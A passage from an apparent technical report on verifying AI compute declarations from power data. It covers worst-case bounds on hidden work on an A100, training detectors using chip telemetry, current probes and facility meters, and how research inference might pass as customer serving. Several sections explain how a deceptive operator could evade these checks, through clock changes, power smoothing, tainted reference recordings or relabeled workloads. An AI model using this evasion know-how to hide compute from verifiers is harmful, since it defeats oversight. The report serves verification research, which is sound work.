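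In a demonstration on an A100, undeclared work equal to at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity passed the energy check. The true maximum for this scenario therefore lies between 0.41 and the formula's upper bound of 1.16. It may be well below 1.16, because the formula assumes the lowest overhead and the lowest energy per operation for both declared and additional work, and a real chip may not achieve all of these at once. The formula also uses datasheet speeds. In the tests, the chip ran only 1.25 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, and using the measured speeds lowers the bound to 0.91.

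The speed of newer chips varies more with numerical precision. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured 1,926 trillion operations per second on a B200 at 16-bit precision and 7,700 trillion at 4-bit, a ratio of 4. With the A100's values of *s* and *b*, this ratio would raise the worst case to 1.56. The datasheet ratio for Nvidia's Rubin is almost 9. Calculating β for either chip would require new energy measurements, because its energy per operation and overhead differ from the A100's.

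### What further checks achieve

A verifier can lower β by learning more about the declared work or by ruling out some kinds of undeclared work. Kimpson and colleagues add such conditions one at a time, so each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column gives the result of their formula for a chip with a declared utilization of 40%.

| Added condition | Value that changes | Worst-case β | Undeclared operations as a share of declared ones, at 40% utilization |
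|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted meter, declared work confirmed to run in 16-bit | Starting point | 1.16 | 280% |
| Verifier re-runs the declared work and knows the operator's clock speed | Uncertainty in declared energy: 1.09 → 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | 75% |
| Undeclared work resembles the model layers tested | Cheapest additional operation: 0.51 → 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | 15% |
| Chip had a program and data loaded throughout | Overhead band: 41.2 → 31.3 W | 0.059 | 12% |

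The energy expected for each declared operation depends on the number format, which an electricity meter cannot confirm. If the verifier could not confirm the format another way, it would have to allow anything from 0.79 to 19.5 pJ per declared operation.

Re-running the declared work on the verifier's own chips measures the energy it needs with the actual program and data, which removes most of the uncertainty about its energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues assume a remaining difference of 0.05 pJ between the verifier's hardware and the operator's. When they repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%, which would correspond to a β of 0.29 to 0.32. For hardware from different vendors, they suppose the difference might be 0.2 pJ, which raises β to 0.54. They did not measure the differences between chip generations, firmware versions or cooling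 systems.

Two chips of the same type can also differ internally. Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*, explain that Nvidia's H100 design has 144 processing units, of which 132 are active in the version they tested. The manufacturer disables the other 12, partly to work around defects, and their positions can vary from chip to chip. Liu and colleagues had to fit their energy model separately to each card, even for cards of the same type. A verifier with a trusted cluster would therefore still have to compare that cluster with a sample of the operator's chips.

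The third row assumes that the operator is hiding useful computation. The 0.51 pJ figure comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing of value, so Kimpson and colleagues measured a layer of a trained language model, Pythia-6.9B, running on real text. Most of the arithmetic was 8-bit and the rest was 16-bit. Each operation used 2.54 or 3.21 pJ, depending on the shape of the data, and the lower end of the statistical margin was 2.53 pJ. At about 2.5 pJ per operation, the same spare energy could power only a fifth as many operations as at 0.51 pJ.

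A verifier has to assume that undeclared work belongs to this class, because it cannot observe whether it does. The assumption is also weakly supported, since the measurement covers only two configurations of one layer. An operator with better software or a different kind of model might do useful work with less energy per operation. Unless the verifier can justify a minimum energy per operation for useful work in general, 0.34 is a safer figure than 0.071.

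The last row excludes the coldest idle state. An operator that uses its chip throughout the period keeps a program and data loaded, so the chip's overhead cannot fall to that of a chip that has not started a program. Even then, the overhead band accounts for about 70% of the remaining β. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that trusted direct readings of the overhead would halve the final β to 0.030.

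### Why re-running work requires the clock speed

When a verifier re-runs a job, it measures the energy at its own chip's clock speed. The operator may have run the job at a different speed, and thus a different voltage. If the voltage can vary by 10% either way, energy per operation can vary by a factor of (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5.

Suppose a job needs 1.5 pJ per operation at the lowest voltage and 2.25 pJ at the highest. A verifier that does not know the clock speed has to accept both. Its uncertainty is then 0.75 pJ, which is 15 times the 0.05 pJ assumed for a re-run at a known speed. The formula then gives a worst case of about 1.0, only slightly better than the original 1.16, even if the two sides use identical chips.

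The verifier could learn the clock speed from readings that the chip signs cryptographically, a rule that fixes the clocks across the facility, or an antenna that picks up the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Kimpson and colleagues judge that none of these is ready to use, so a verifier cannot achieve any of the table's values below 1.16 today, even with a suitable cluster for re-running work.

The unknown clock speed is also a reason to doubt that 1.16 is an upper limit. During the main test the A100 kept its clock within 3% of a constant speed, close to its maximum. An operator that slowed the clock could use less energy per operation for both declared and undeclared work. If both minimum values fell by a factor of 1.5, the formula would give almost 1.5. The true increase would be smaller, because a slower chip also does fewer operations.

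### From one chip to a data center

All the energy measurements used to calculate β come from one chip model, the A100 (2020), running one driver version on one cluster. The formulas apply to other chips, but those chips need their own measured values.

The readings came from the A100's energy counter. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for it, and Kimpson and colleagues took their 5% allowance from the documentation for much older chips. The counter was adequate for a laboratory test in which nobody was trying to falsify it. An external meter would have its own calibration error and would also measure power conversion and, depending on its position, cooling, all of which would widen the overhead band. An error of 0.03 in PUE at the invented site from the monthly reconciliation amounts to 33 W per active chip, slightly more than the 31.3 W band in the last row of the table.

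No version of β yet exists for a whole data center. An operator can choose how to divide its declared work among thousands of chips and number formats, while the chips share cooling and power equipment. Kimpson and colleagues leave the precise bound for this case as an open question, so multiplying the single-chip value by the number of chips would give only a rough estimate.

The calculation also uses only total energy. A second-by-second record of power use could tighten the bound because a real chip cannot change its power arbitrarily, and an operator that declares a schedule has to follow it. It might also help identify the kind of work.

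### Comparison with the error for an honest operator

For an honest operator, the error in the monthly reconciliation was equivalent to 14% of the declared chip-hours, or 5% after calibration. The corresponding figure in the first row of the table is 280%, measured in operations rather than chip-hours. The gap is large partly because energy per operation varies more than chip power does, and partly because an undeclared operation can use much less energy than a declared one.

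The energy needed for an undeclared operation strongly affects how much computation can be concealed, even when the verifier knows the declared work well. Suppose the verifier knew that declared operations used 2 pJ each, give or take 10%. The worst-case β would still be 0.75 if an undeclared operation could use as little as 0.51 pJ, but it would fall to 0.19 if the minimum were 2.53 pJ. Better information about how much energy useful computation needs could therefore help as much as a more accurate account of the declared work.

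Estimates of FLOP from power are also less accurate when the operator tries to deceive the estimator. *FLOP Around and Find Out* extends the earlier Jetson demonstration to two Nvidia V100s and 88 configurations of a small training program. Using power readings alone, the estimator had a median error of 12.9% on jobs excluded from calibration. A version with more inputs and a small neural network reduced this to 10.4%. Jobs designed to mislead the estimator raised the median error to about 25%. That error is far smaller than β might suggest, but it comes from one person's attempts on one small system, so a determined operator might cause a larger one.

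More detailed models further reduce the error for honest work. Liu and colleagues found that using a single fixed energy per operation on a B200 gave an average error of 5.9% and a maximum of 25% across known programs. Their full model reduced these to 0.7% and 2.4%. However, it requires counts of arithmetic and data transfers inside the chip, which a verifier would have to get through software that the operator controls.

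An alarm threshold based on the error expected for an honest operator would sometimes flag honest operators whose data, software or clock settings are unusual. A threshold based on the worst-case error would avoid this, but an operator could then hide more operations on an A100 than it declared.

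## Telling training from inference by power draw

Training and inference load chips in different patterns, which may be visible in a second-by-second power record but not in a monthly energy total.

### The rhythm of training

A training run repeats one cycle, called an iteration, many thousands of times. In the forward pass, each chip runs its share of a batch of data through the model. In the backward pass, it works back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. The chips then exchange and combine their results and update the parameters. No chip can begin the next iteration until the exchange is complete, so thousands of chips raise and lower their power draw together.

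Inference consists only of forward passes. A chip first processes the prompt, many tokens at once, and then generates the answer one token at a time. Prompt processing is limited mainly by the chip's arithmetic rate and usually draws more power than generation, which is limited mainly by memory. Serving software adds new requests to the batch and removes finished ones at every step, and each copy of the model handles different requests. In ordinary serving, the copies' power draw therefore does not rise and fall in sync.

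Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that, because of the backward pass, training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. They consider this a constraint that no operator can escape. But a power meter does not measure the number of tokens processed, and a chip that reads prompts without pause may draw as much power as one that trains, but process more tokens. Rahman and Tajdari also tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100. In 35% of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range for training. A verifier therefore needs to know how the load changes over time as well as how high it is.

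The length of an iteration depends on the model, the batch size and the number of chips. In large training jobs, Choukse and colleagues observed power swings that repeated at intervals from about one second to tens of seconds. NASPI (2026), a North American forum on grid measurement, puts the typical frequency at 0.1 to 1 Hz, or one to ten seconds per iteration.

Estimates of the size of the swing vary widely. According to *EasyRider*, large clusters can shed 80% to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second at the end of an iteration. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) assumes an average drop of only 30%. Part of the difference may be due to software that overlaps the exchange of results with computation, which leaves the chips idle for less time. The swings also became more pronounced when Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned a language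 model on increasing numbers of servers.

### Classifiers trained on labeled examples

One way to recognize training is to record many known workloads and let a classifier learn the differences. Rahman and Tajdari did this in June 2026 with on-chip telemetry. Once a second, they collected nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report through standard software, including power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic. Their 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, took about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They tried to disguise about half of the training runs.

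The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second windows from held-out runs as training or non-training. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others as training. If the same error rate held at a site with 10,000 chips serving customers, the classifier would wrongly flag about 300 of them at any moment. Requiring several flags in a row would not help if one kind of serving caused most of the errors.

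The classifier transferred well to new hardware if it had been trained on several types of GPU. Trained on eight types and tested on ordinary workloads on the ninth, it was at least 99% accurate in every case. When it was trained on a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-center GPUs often fell below 50%.

The classifier reached 98% accuracy using all nine readings together, so it might do worse with power alone. One reading per second is also too slow to follow a one-second rhythm, and the classifier relies partly on other clues, such as how memory use grows at the start of a job. Rahman and Tajdari say their results also depend on tamper-resistant hardware to protect the readings from the operator. On one desktop computer, they compared the GPU's power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall. During ordinary work, the wall reading rose by about 0.97 W for each extra watt the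 GPU reported, which suggests the GPU's sensor is reasonably accurate when nobody interferes with it.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took measurements with an external probe instead of the operator's software. They clamped a Rogowski coil, which detects changes in current through the magnetic field the current produces, around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The probe took 10 million readings per second. It cannot detect a steady current, so it could not replace an energy meter.

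The study's dataset contains 930 five-second recordings of power draw during ordinary work. For each of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, it has ten recordings of inference and ten of each of three types of training. The other 250 recordings cover 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip. A random forest, tested on language models left out of its training data, sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

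The clearest sign of training was the weight update, when the chip changes the model's parameters. This step is probably limited by memory, so the current dips briefly and fluctuates differently than in the forward and backward passes. The classifier was still 95% accurate with the probe's sampling rate reduced to about 38,000 readings per second.

Gargiulo and Kulp used the same model and batch size for training and inference, so the classifier could not tell them apart by model or batch size. However, their "inference" consisted entirely of forward passes like those used to read a prompt. It did not include generating answers token by token, which is a large part of serving customers, so the 97% is not an estimate of accuracy on a real service.

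In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson tested these classifiers on new recordings. A version that Gargiulo and Kulp had trained on both ordinary and disguised work flagged every window of honest prompt reading as training. Another version, trained only on ordinary work, flagged 2.4% of these windows but missed one run of hidden training entirely. Kimpson used a much smaller model and a slower sampling rate, which may explain part of the failure. But a verifier would face similar differences at a real site and could not tell in advance which error to expect.

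### Comparing the current with declared work

Kimpson's own detector, released in November 2026, learns what the declared work looks like and flags everything else, as in Baker and colleagues' Option C. It therefore needs no examples of training. An alarm means the chip is doing something undeclared, which may or may not be training. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time.

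The data are 23.4 hours of current readings from one H200, again recorded with an external coil. The declared work was token generation, prompt reading and idling, all with one language model of 168 million parameters. For each five-second window, the detector calculates 25 features of the current's fluctuations that don't depend on their overall size. An isolation forest algorithm then scores how unusual the window is compared with recordings of declared work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the windows in a separate set of declared recordings exceeded it.

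On the test day, the detector calculated a new score every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive scores were above the threshold. Kimpson inserted episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, into recordings of declared inference. The detector found all 188 complete episodes. The median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while an earlier alarm was still active.

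The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, during the 8.35 hours that were idle time. Only 28 minutes were token generation, and none were prompt reading. The detector raised no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but with so little data the true rate during token generation could be as high as 6.3 an hour, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that the detector finds training than that it avoids flagging honest customer serving.

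### Why a faulty reference recording undermines the check

The detector learns what is normal from one set of declared recordings, and a second set determines how unusual a window must be to count as suspicious. Kimpson tested the effect of leaving some kinds of declared work out of the recordings.

| Work used to teach the detector | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden training episodes | Alarms on declared work |
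|---|---|---|---|
| Token generation, prompt reading, idle | Token generation, idle | All 188 detected | One in 8.8 hours |
| Token generation | Token generation | 164 of 188 began with the alarm already on | On for 99.97% of idle time |
| Token generation | Token generation, idle | All 188 missed | None |

In the second row, the reference contains no examples of idle chips, so the detector flags them as undeclared work. The constant alarms make the detector useless, but the verifier can tell from them that something is wrong with the reference.

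The failure in the last row is harder to notice. The detector still scores idling as unusual, but the recordings used to set the threshold now include idling, so the threshold has to rise from 0.63 to 0.79 to accept it. That is above the scores of the hidden training, so the detector misses it. The detector also raises no alarms on declared work, so the verifier may conclude that everything is in order.

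A reference recording that contains training can have the same effect. The detector learns to treat the training as normal, or its threshold ends up too high to flag it. The verifier therefore has to make sure that only declared work runs during the recording, but the recording is made on the operator's chip, running software the operator controls.

A verifier can check for such failures by running known training and seeing whether the detector flags it. In this kind of test, the detector with the complete reference flagged every window of ordinary training, while the one in the last row flagged only 0.17%. A detector that passes may still miss hidden training, because some training produces a signal much closer to that of declared work than the known example does.

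Even a clean reference may be too narrow. References that Kimpson built from about four minutes of token generation in a single session flagged 29% of the token generation recorded on other days. The full reference covered several sessions and flagged 0.6% on the test day. A commercial service may run many models under changing loads, and the reference would have to include each kind of work. Kimpson did not test how much recording this would take.

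### Following the rhythm at a facility meter

A probe on every chip would be expensive at a large site. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore tested whether one meter for a whole facility could find a large training run (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). They had no second-by-second power data from a real facility, so they simulated it.

The training part of the simulation follows Ko and Zhu. Each run has its own rate of between 0.5 and 1.5 iterations per second. The high-power phase takes up 55% to 80% of each iteration, and power drops by about 30% for the rest. The main job uses 90% of the AI workload's peak power, while four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the other 10%. The detector has to classify the main job as training or inference.

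The time per iteration varies during a real training run, because every iteration has to wait for the slowest chip. An overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow the whole job for anywhere from tens of seconds to hours. Over a five-minute power recording, this variation spreads the signal over many frequencies and flattens the single-frequency peak that a simple test would look for.

Kimpson and colleagues follow the drift with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. They divide the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each and calculate the strength of the power fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The contrast of a frequency is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its strength to the median strength in that frame. A frequency 20 times as strong as the median has a contrast of about 3.

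The detector then looks for a path through the frames that stays on high-contrast frequencies without jumping around. Its score is

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max_{\text{all paths}}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j - \sum_{j=2}^{N} |k_j - k_{j-1}|\right]$$

where *N* is the number of frames, *L*<sub>j</sub> is the contrast at the path's frequency in frame *j*, and *k*<sub>j</sub> is the position of that frequency in the list of 23. Moving to a neighboring frequency, 0.0625 Hz away, costs one point.

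Suppose a training run slows from 0.9375 to 0.875 Hz between two frames. The contrast is now 3 at the new frequency and 0.5 at the old one. Moving to the new frequency gains 2.5 points and incurs a one-point penalty, so the best path follows the rhythm. If a random fluctuation produced a contrast of 3 five positions away, the penalty for moving there would be five points, more than the path could gain in that frame. The path can therefore follow a slow drift but gains little from jumping between random peaks. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path without scoring every possible one.

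With the alarm threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows, the detector found every training run when the drift was small or moderate, and 96% at the largest drift tried. A standard test for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window would still mean about three false alarms a day at an honest site, since a day has 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues reduced false alarms by combining the evidence from many windows. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the combined test raised three false alarms.

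These rates depend on how realistic the simulation is. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements, including reports of oscillations near 1 Hz that others had linked to AI data centers, but they could not check it against detailed facility data. The inference model has weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves from descriptions of serving software and have not compared it with real recordings. If real serving is more rhythmic than they assume, false alarms will be more common. They recommend setting the threshold using recordings made at the site when no training is running, but the verifier would then again need a reference it can trust.

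The four studies also tested attempts to disguise training. Disguise made training harder to detect in some cases, and it usually reduced throughput or made training less efficient. The size of these losses at the scale of a frontier model is unknown.

### How fast the meter has to be

The facility detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings per second and averages each over no more than half a second.

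| Readings per second | Averaging time | Share of training windows detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | About 100% |
| 2 | None | About 100% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

Averaging matters because it can cancel out the rhythm. For a rhythm of frequency *f* and an averaging time of τ seconds, the share of the swing that remains is

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f \tau)}{\pi f \tau}\right|$$

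If power draw oscillates at 1 Hz, averaging over half a second leaves 64% of the swing, and averaging over one second removes it entirely because each reading covers one full cycle.

The limit of two readings per second holds only if the meter does not filter out fast signals before sampling. At that rate, a meter can correctly represent only rhythms up to 1 Hz, half its sampling rate. Faster rhythms appear at a false, lower frequency, so a 1.3 Hz rhythm looks like one of 0.7 Hz. The detector can still find the run, because it does not need the true frequency. Many instruments have a filter to prevent such errors. If the filter is sharp, the meter would need about 3.4 readings per second, twice the highest frequency that the detector searches.

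Energy readings for billing or scheduling are far too infrequent to show one-second iterations. According to Choukse and colleagues, utilities typically compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, each of which would contain hundreds of iterations. Phasor measurement units, the sensors that grid operators use to monitor voltage and current, are fast enough. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) gives their usual rate as 30 or 60 readings per second. PNNL's *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026) concludes that these sensors measure slow oscillations very well but are less accurate for faster ones.

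A fast meter does not help if an iteration is too long for the detector's search range. At NASPI's lower limit of 0.1 Hz, an iteration lasts ten seconds, so a 16-second frame contains fewer than two complete cycles. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) also gives one to ten seconds as a representative range, so some ordinary training runs may fall below the search's 0.3 Hz lower limit. A verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but the detector would then track changes in the iteration rate less closely.

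### Innocent loads that resemble training

The facility detector responds to a regular cycle of high and low power, whatever causes it. To see how often this would be misleading, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model, including inference requests that arrive in regular waves, a non-AI program with a similar cycle, and a power controller that switches back and forth. Three more elaborate classifiers labeled each of the five loads as training in at least 97% of recordings, even though they separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly.

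One of the simulated loads goes through all the steps of training but discards the updated parameters, so no model improves. Its power record is identical to that of real training, so no software can tell the two apart from that record alone. Kimpson's current-based detector also flagged every window of a real run that discarded its updates.

The more likely source of false alarms is genuine inference that runs on a regular schedule. Some services use separate servers to process prompts, and under steady demand these servers may run similar batches repeatedly. Developers also run large batches of inference offline, for example to evaluate a model. Much of this offline work is research, so a false alarm could still help the verifier find research that the operator had declared as customer serving. But the verifier could not tell from the alarm alone whether the inference was for research or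 for customers.

Equipment can also produce a rhythm. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found a fluctuation of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz that came from the chip's own power management and appeared whenever the load varied. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe a larger case in the territory of Dominion, a Virginia utility, where an oscillation of about 14.7 Hz spread from an area with many data centers and lasted about two hours. The owner of one facility confirmed that its backup power units had caused it. The oscillation was well above the frequencies the training detector searches, but it shows that a facility's electrical equipment can create a strong rhythm without any change in the computing.

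A verifier could keep a list of the rhythms that a site's equipment produces and ignore alarms that match them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their instruments. The verifier would need access to the site to compile this list, and might miss a training run that has one of the listed rhythms.

### From one chip to a whole site

None of the four studies tested an external meter on a real multi-chip training run. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each used a single GPU. Rahman and Tajdari's largest systems were eight-GPU servers. They detected at least 99.6% of training on these servers, even when they tried to disguise it, but they used on-chip readings that included data traffic between the GPUs. The facility-level results come from simulation.

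Signals that distinguish training from inference on one chip may not reach a site meter. A GPU's power draw can change within microseconds, but its power supply smooths the change, and Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that changes at the facility level therefore take at least about 50 milliseconds. Many features in Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier describe much faster fluctuations. To use them, a verifier would need probes close to the chips, and neither single-GPU study tested one probe on several chips at once.

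More probes would produce more false alarms. One alarm in 8.35 idle hours is a low rate for one chip, but 1,000 idle chips at that rate would produce about 120 alarms an hour. A verifier could ignore alarms unless they came from many chips at once, since a large training run occupies thousands of them. However, a harmless change in the declared software might also trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once.

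The once-a-second rhythm should become easier to detect as the number of chips increases. On a single A100, which does not have to wait for other chips, the rhythm changed the power by only about 0.4%. In a large job, the chips pause together, so the swing grows in proportion to their number, while independent fluctuations grow only with the square root of the number. With 10,000 chips, the shared rhythm would be 10,000 times as large as one chip's swing, but the combined fluctuation from their power controllers would be only about 100 times as large as that from one controller. Fluctuations from independent copies of a model that serve customers also grow with the square root of the number of copies. Kimpson and colleagues simulated all the inference as a single copy, which probably made it noisier than at a real site.

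Field measurements confirm that computing can cause regular power swings that grid sensors detect. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe a year of data from Dominion's grid sensors. Analysis showed that swings of about 0.40 Hz, which at first looked like a stability problem, came from a repeating data-center workload. The frequency alone could not have identified the work as training, since it also lies within the range of the A100's power controller.

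Power smoothing like that described by Ardestani and colleagues can remove the training rhythm before it reaches the meter, so a missing rhythm does not rule out training. Smoothing may become more common as utilities restrict power swings. Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, limits a facility's fluctuations between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 MW. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* estimates that 100,000 H100s training one model would produce a fluctuation of about 25 MW at the frequency of their iterations. An operator could meet the limit with partial smoothing, which might leave enough of the rhythm for a sensitive meter to detect.

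Many sites will also be allowed to do some training. The detector would then find the rhythm of the declared runs, and the verifier would have to work out whether another run was hidden among them or a declared run was larger than stated. Kimpson and colleagues would determine the size of a run from the energy total, but that total only weakly constrains a deceptive operator.

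## Telling research inference from customer serving

A site that trains no models can still do a large amount of AI research through inference. A developer's coding agents write and launch experiments, its models produce data for later training runs, and its evaluations test each new version on thousands of questions. An operator with a cap on its research compute would gain by declaring this research as customer serving. At the invented site, that relabeling did not change the meter reading.

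Research agents and paying customers can use the same copy of a model at the same moment. When serving software combines their requests in one batch, no meter could separate the power used for research from the power used for customers, because the requests differ only in who sent them and what happens to the answers. Some requests are also hard to classify. An employee may use the public product for research, and a developer may later train on a customer's conversation. A declaration would need rules for such cases before anyone could check it.

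No published study appears to have tested whether power readings can separate research inference from customer serving. Gargiulo and Kulp sorted current readings into training, inference and non-AI work, but did not divide inference by user. An alarm from the detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* indicates only that work was undeclared, not whom it was for. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* is about how much computation ran, not what type it was. The evidence on possible differences between the two therefore comes from research with other aims.

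### What research compute consists of

Research has no single power profile because it is a mixture of workloads. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. The share for final runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The final runs' share of all operations was probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

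Denain and Wu do not say how much of the remainder was inference, but figures for the open Olmo 3 models give some idea. Morrison and colleagues report that development, including failed runs and comparisons of methods, took 82.2% of the project's 8.34 million H100 GPU-hours. That total excludes the inference on AMD chips that produced synthetic training data. In the training stages specific to the larger reasoning model, generating answers for reinforcement learning used 87% of the energy. Morrison and colleagues call this work "functionally identical" to large-scale serving and say it uses about the same energy per token.

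Research and customer inference could still differ in how and when they load the chips. The table below shows how visible each difference is likely to be, assuming the verifier owns the meters and the operator does not disguise its work.

| Possible difference | Chip meter | Rack meter | Site meter | Commercial use that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily and weekly cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless other work fills the quiet hours | Global traffic, overnight batch jobs |
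| Steady or bursty load | Yes | Partly | Mostly averages out | Batch jobs, customers' automated requests |
| Length of prompts and answers | Yes, with a fast probe | Doubtful | No | Customers' coding agents |
| Energy per token | Only with a token count | Only with a token count | Only with a token count and estimates of all other energy use | Batch jobs |
| Alternating generation and weight updates | Yes | Often | Only for a large, synchronized run | Customers training their own models |
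| Small training runs beside inference | Yes, in a one-GPU test | Untested | Probably not | Customers' fine-tuning |

### Daily and weekly demand

People use chatbots less at night. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of commercial serving records, found that demand peaked in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar cycle in a year of records from one inference platform, covering 6.12 billion requests from about 315,000 users. Traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and lower overnight and at weekends. A developer's agents can work through the night, so a load that never falls might indicate research.

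This difference would be easier to detect at a site meter than any other, because the daily cycle is slow and all copies of a model share it. Hourly readings would be enough. But ordinary business can also produce a flat load. An operator earns nothing from idle chips, so it has a reason to fill the quiet hours with discounted batch jobs, such as processing a customer's documents overnight. Global traffic also flattens the load. If three regions had equal demand that rose and fell as daily sine waves eight hours apart, the total would be constant. The operator can also send requests to whichever site has free chips, so one site's load need not follow its own region's day.

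Suppose customer serving draws 100 MW in the afternoon and 60 MW at night, but the meter reads 100 MW around the clock. If the verifier has a trusted source for the customer-serving load, it can conclude that 40 MW of other work ran at night, but not whether that work was research or batch jobs for customers. An operator could avoid this scrutiny by delaying its research agents so that their load rose and fell with customer demand.

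Customer demand also changes over time. On Nixon and colleagues' platform, daily requests rose until late summer or fall 2025 and then declined into early 2026, while token counts followed a somewhat different path. A verifier would have to keep updating its estimate of normal demand.

### Steady work and bursts of requests

An evaluation or a data-generation job has all its prompts ready at the start, so it can keep a chip continuously busy, whereas a chip serving customers has to wait for them to send requests. Wang and colleagues found that the pattern of arrivals affected the shape of the power record more than any other factor they tested. With steady work, the combined power of the GPUs stayed within a band of about 20 W. When requests were sparse or bursty, the GPUs fell idle between them, and the band widened to as much as 1,100 W.

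Even steady work causes small, regular changes in power. If requests of equal length start together, they also finish together, and the power changes slightly each time a new group replaces them. A chip meter might show this, but it would mostly disappear at a site meter because the fluctuations of independent copies of a model largely cancel out.

Even in chip-level measurements, a burst is weak evidence of who sent the requests. *ServeGen* describes a role-playing service where people's chat requests arrived without bursts all day, and a general-purpose model whose bursts probably came from customers' programs submitting many requests at once. Most models on Nixon and colleagues' platform had bursty traffic, and some users sent requests at regular intervals, which suggests scheduled jobs. A research agent can also produce bursts, since it may send several requests in quick succession and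 then wait for an experiment to finish.

### Length of prompts and answers

A coding agent reads large amounts of code and often writes only a few lines, so most of its tokens are in the prompt. Reading a prompt and generating an answer produce different patterns in the current. When Kimpson gave the current-based detector only recordings of token generation as a reference, it flagged every window of prompt reading as unfamiliar. A fast probe on the chip could therefore probably distinguish prompt-heavy work from answer-heavy work.

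This would help to identify agents, but customers use agents too. On Nixon and colleagues' platform, the average request had about 5,800 tokens of input and 410 of output. The imbalance was greater for MiniMax-M2.5, which customers used heavily for coding and agents. Some research inference instead produces more output than input. The answers that Olmo 3 generated during reinforcement learning averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

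Average power is much less useful than the fast trace for telling research inference from customer serving. For an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200 with 32 requests in progress, Wang and colleagues' equation gives about 660 W with 2,048-token prompts and 128-token answers, and about 650 W with 512-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. The difference is smaller than the equation's typical error, and a rack meter that averaged over many chips with mixed requests would be unlikely to reveal it.

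Caching makes prompt length even less informative, because two prompts of the same length can need very different amounts of computation. An agent usually sends the whole conversation again with each request, and the server can reuse its earlier calculations for the repeated part. In Nixon and colleagues' records, the server reused calculations for either almost all of the input or almost none of it in most requests.

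### Energy per token

Research jobs that don't need immediate answers can run in large batches, which cut energy per token by a factor of 17 to 72 in Wang and colleagues' tests. Low energy per token could therefore be a sign of research. However, the verifier would need a trustworthy token count to calculate it, because a meter records only energy. Commercial batch jobs would also use little energy per token, and research agents that need quick replies would use a lot.

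A token count would be more useful for testing the declared total. Suppose a site uses 7 gigawatt-hours (GWh) for serving customers and 3 GWh for running the developer's own agents, but the operator declares all 10 GWh as customer serving. If the verifier has a reliable count of customers' tokens and divides 10 GWh by it, the energy per token comes out about 43% too high.

The operator could plausibly explain the excess. Wang and colleagues found that storing a model's parameters in 8-bit instead of 16-bit form cut energy per token by a median of 30%. A verifier that expected the 8-bit version would see the same 43% excess if the operator had only served customers, but with the 16-bit version. An operator could also serve customers at lower clock speeds, let the verifier assume normal ones, and use the energy it saved for research. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement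 Learning for Large Language Models*, saved up to 28% of GPU energy per token by lowering the clocks of H100s during reinforcement learning, with less than 1% loss of throughput in that case.

Re-running a sample of requests would narrow these uncertainties only if the verifier could confirm that the operator kept the same settings and similar batch sizes for the whole period.

### Alternating generation and weight updates

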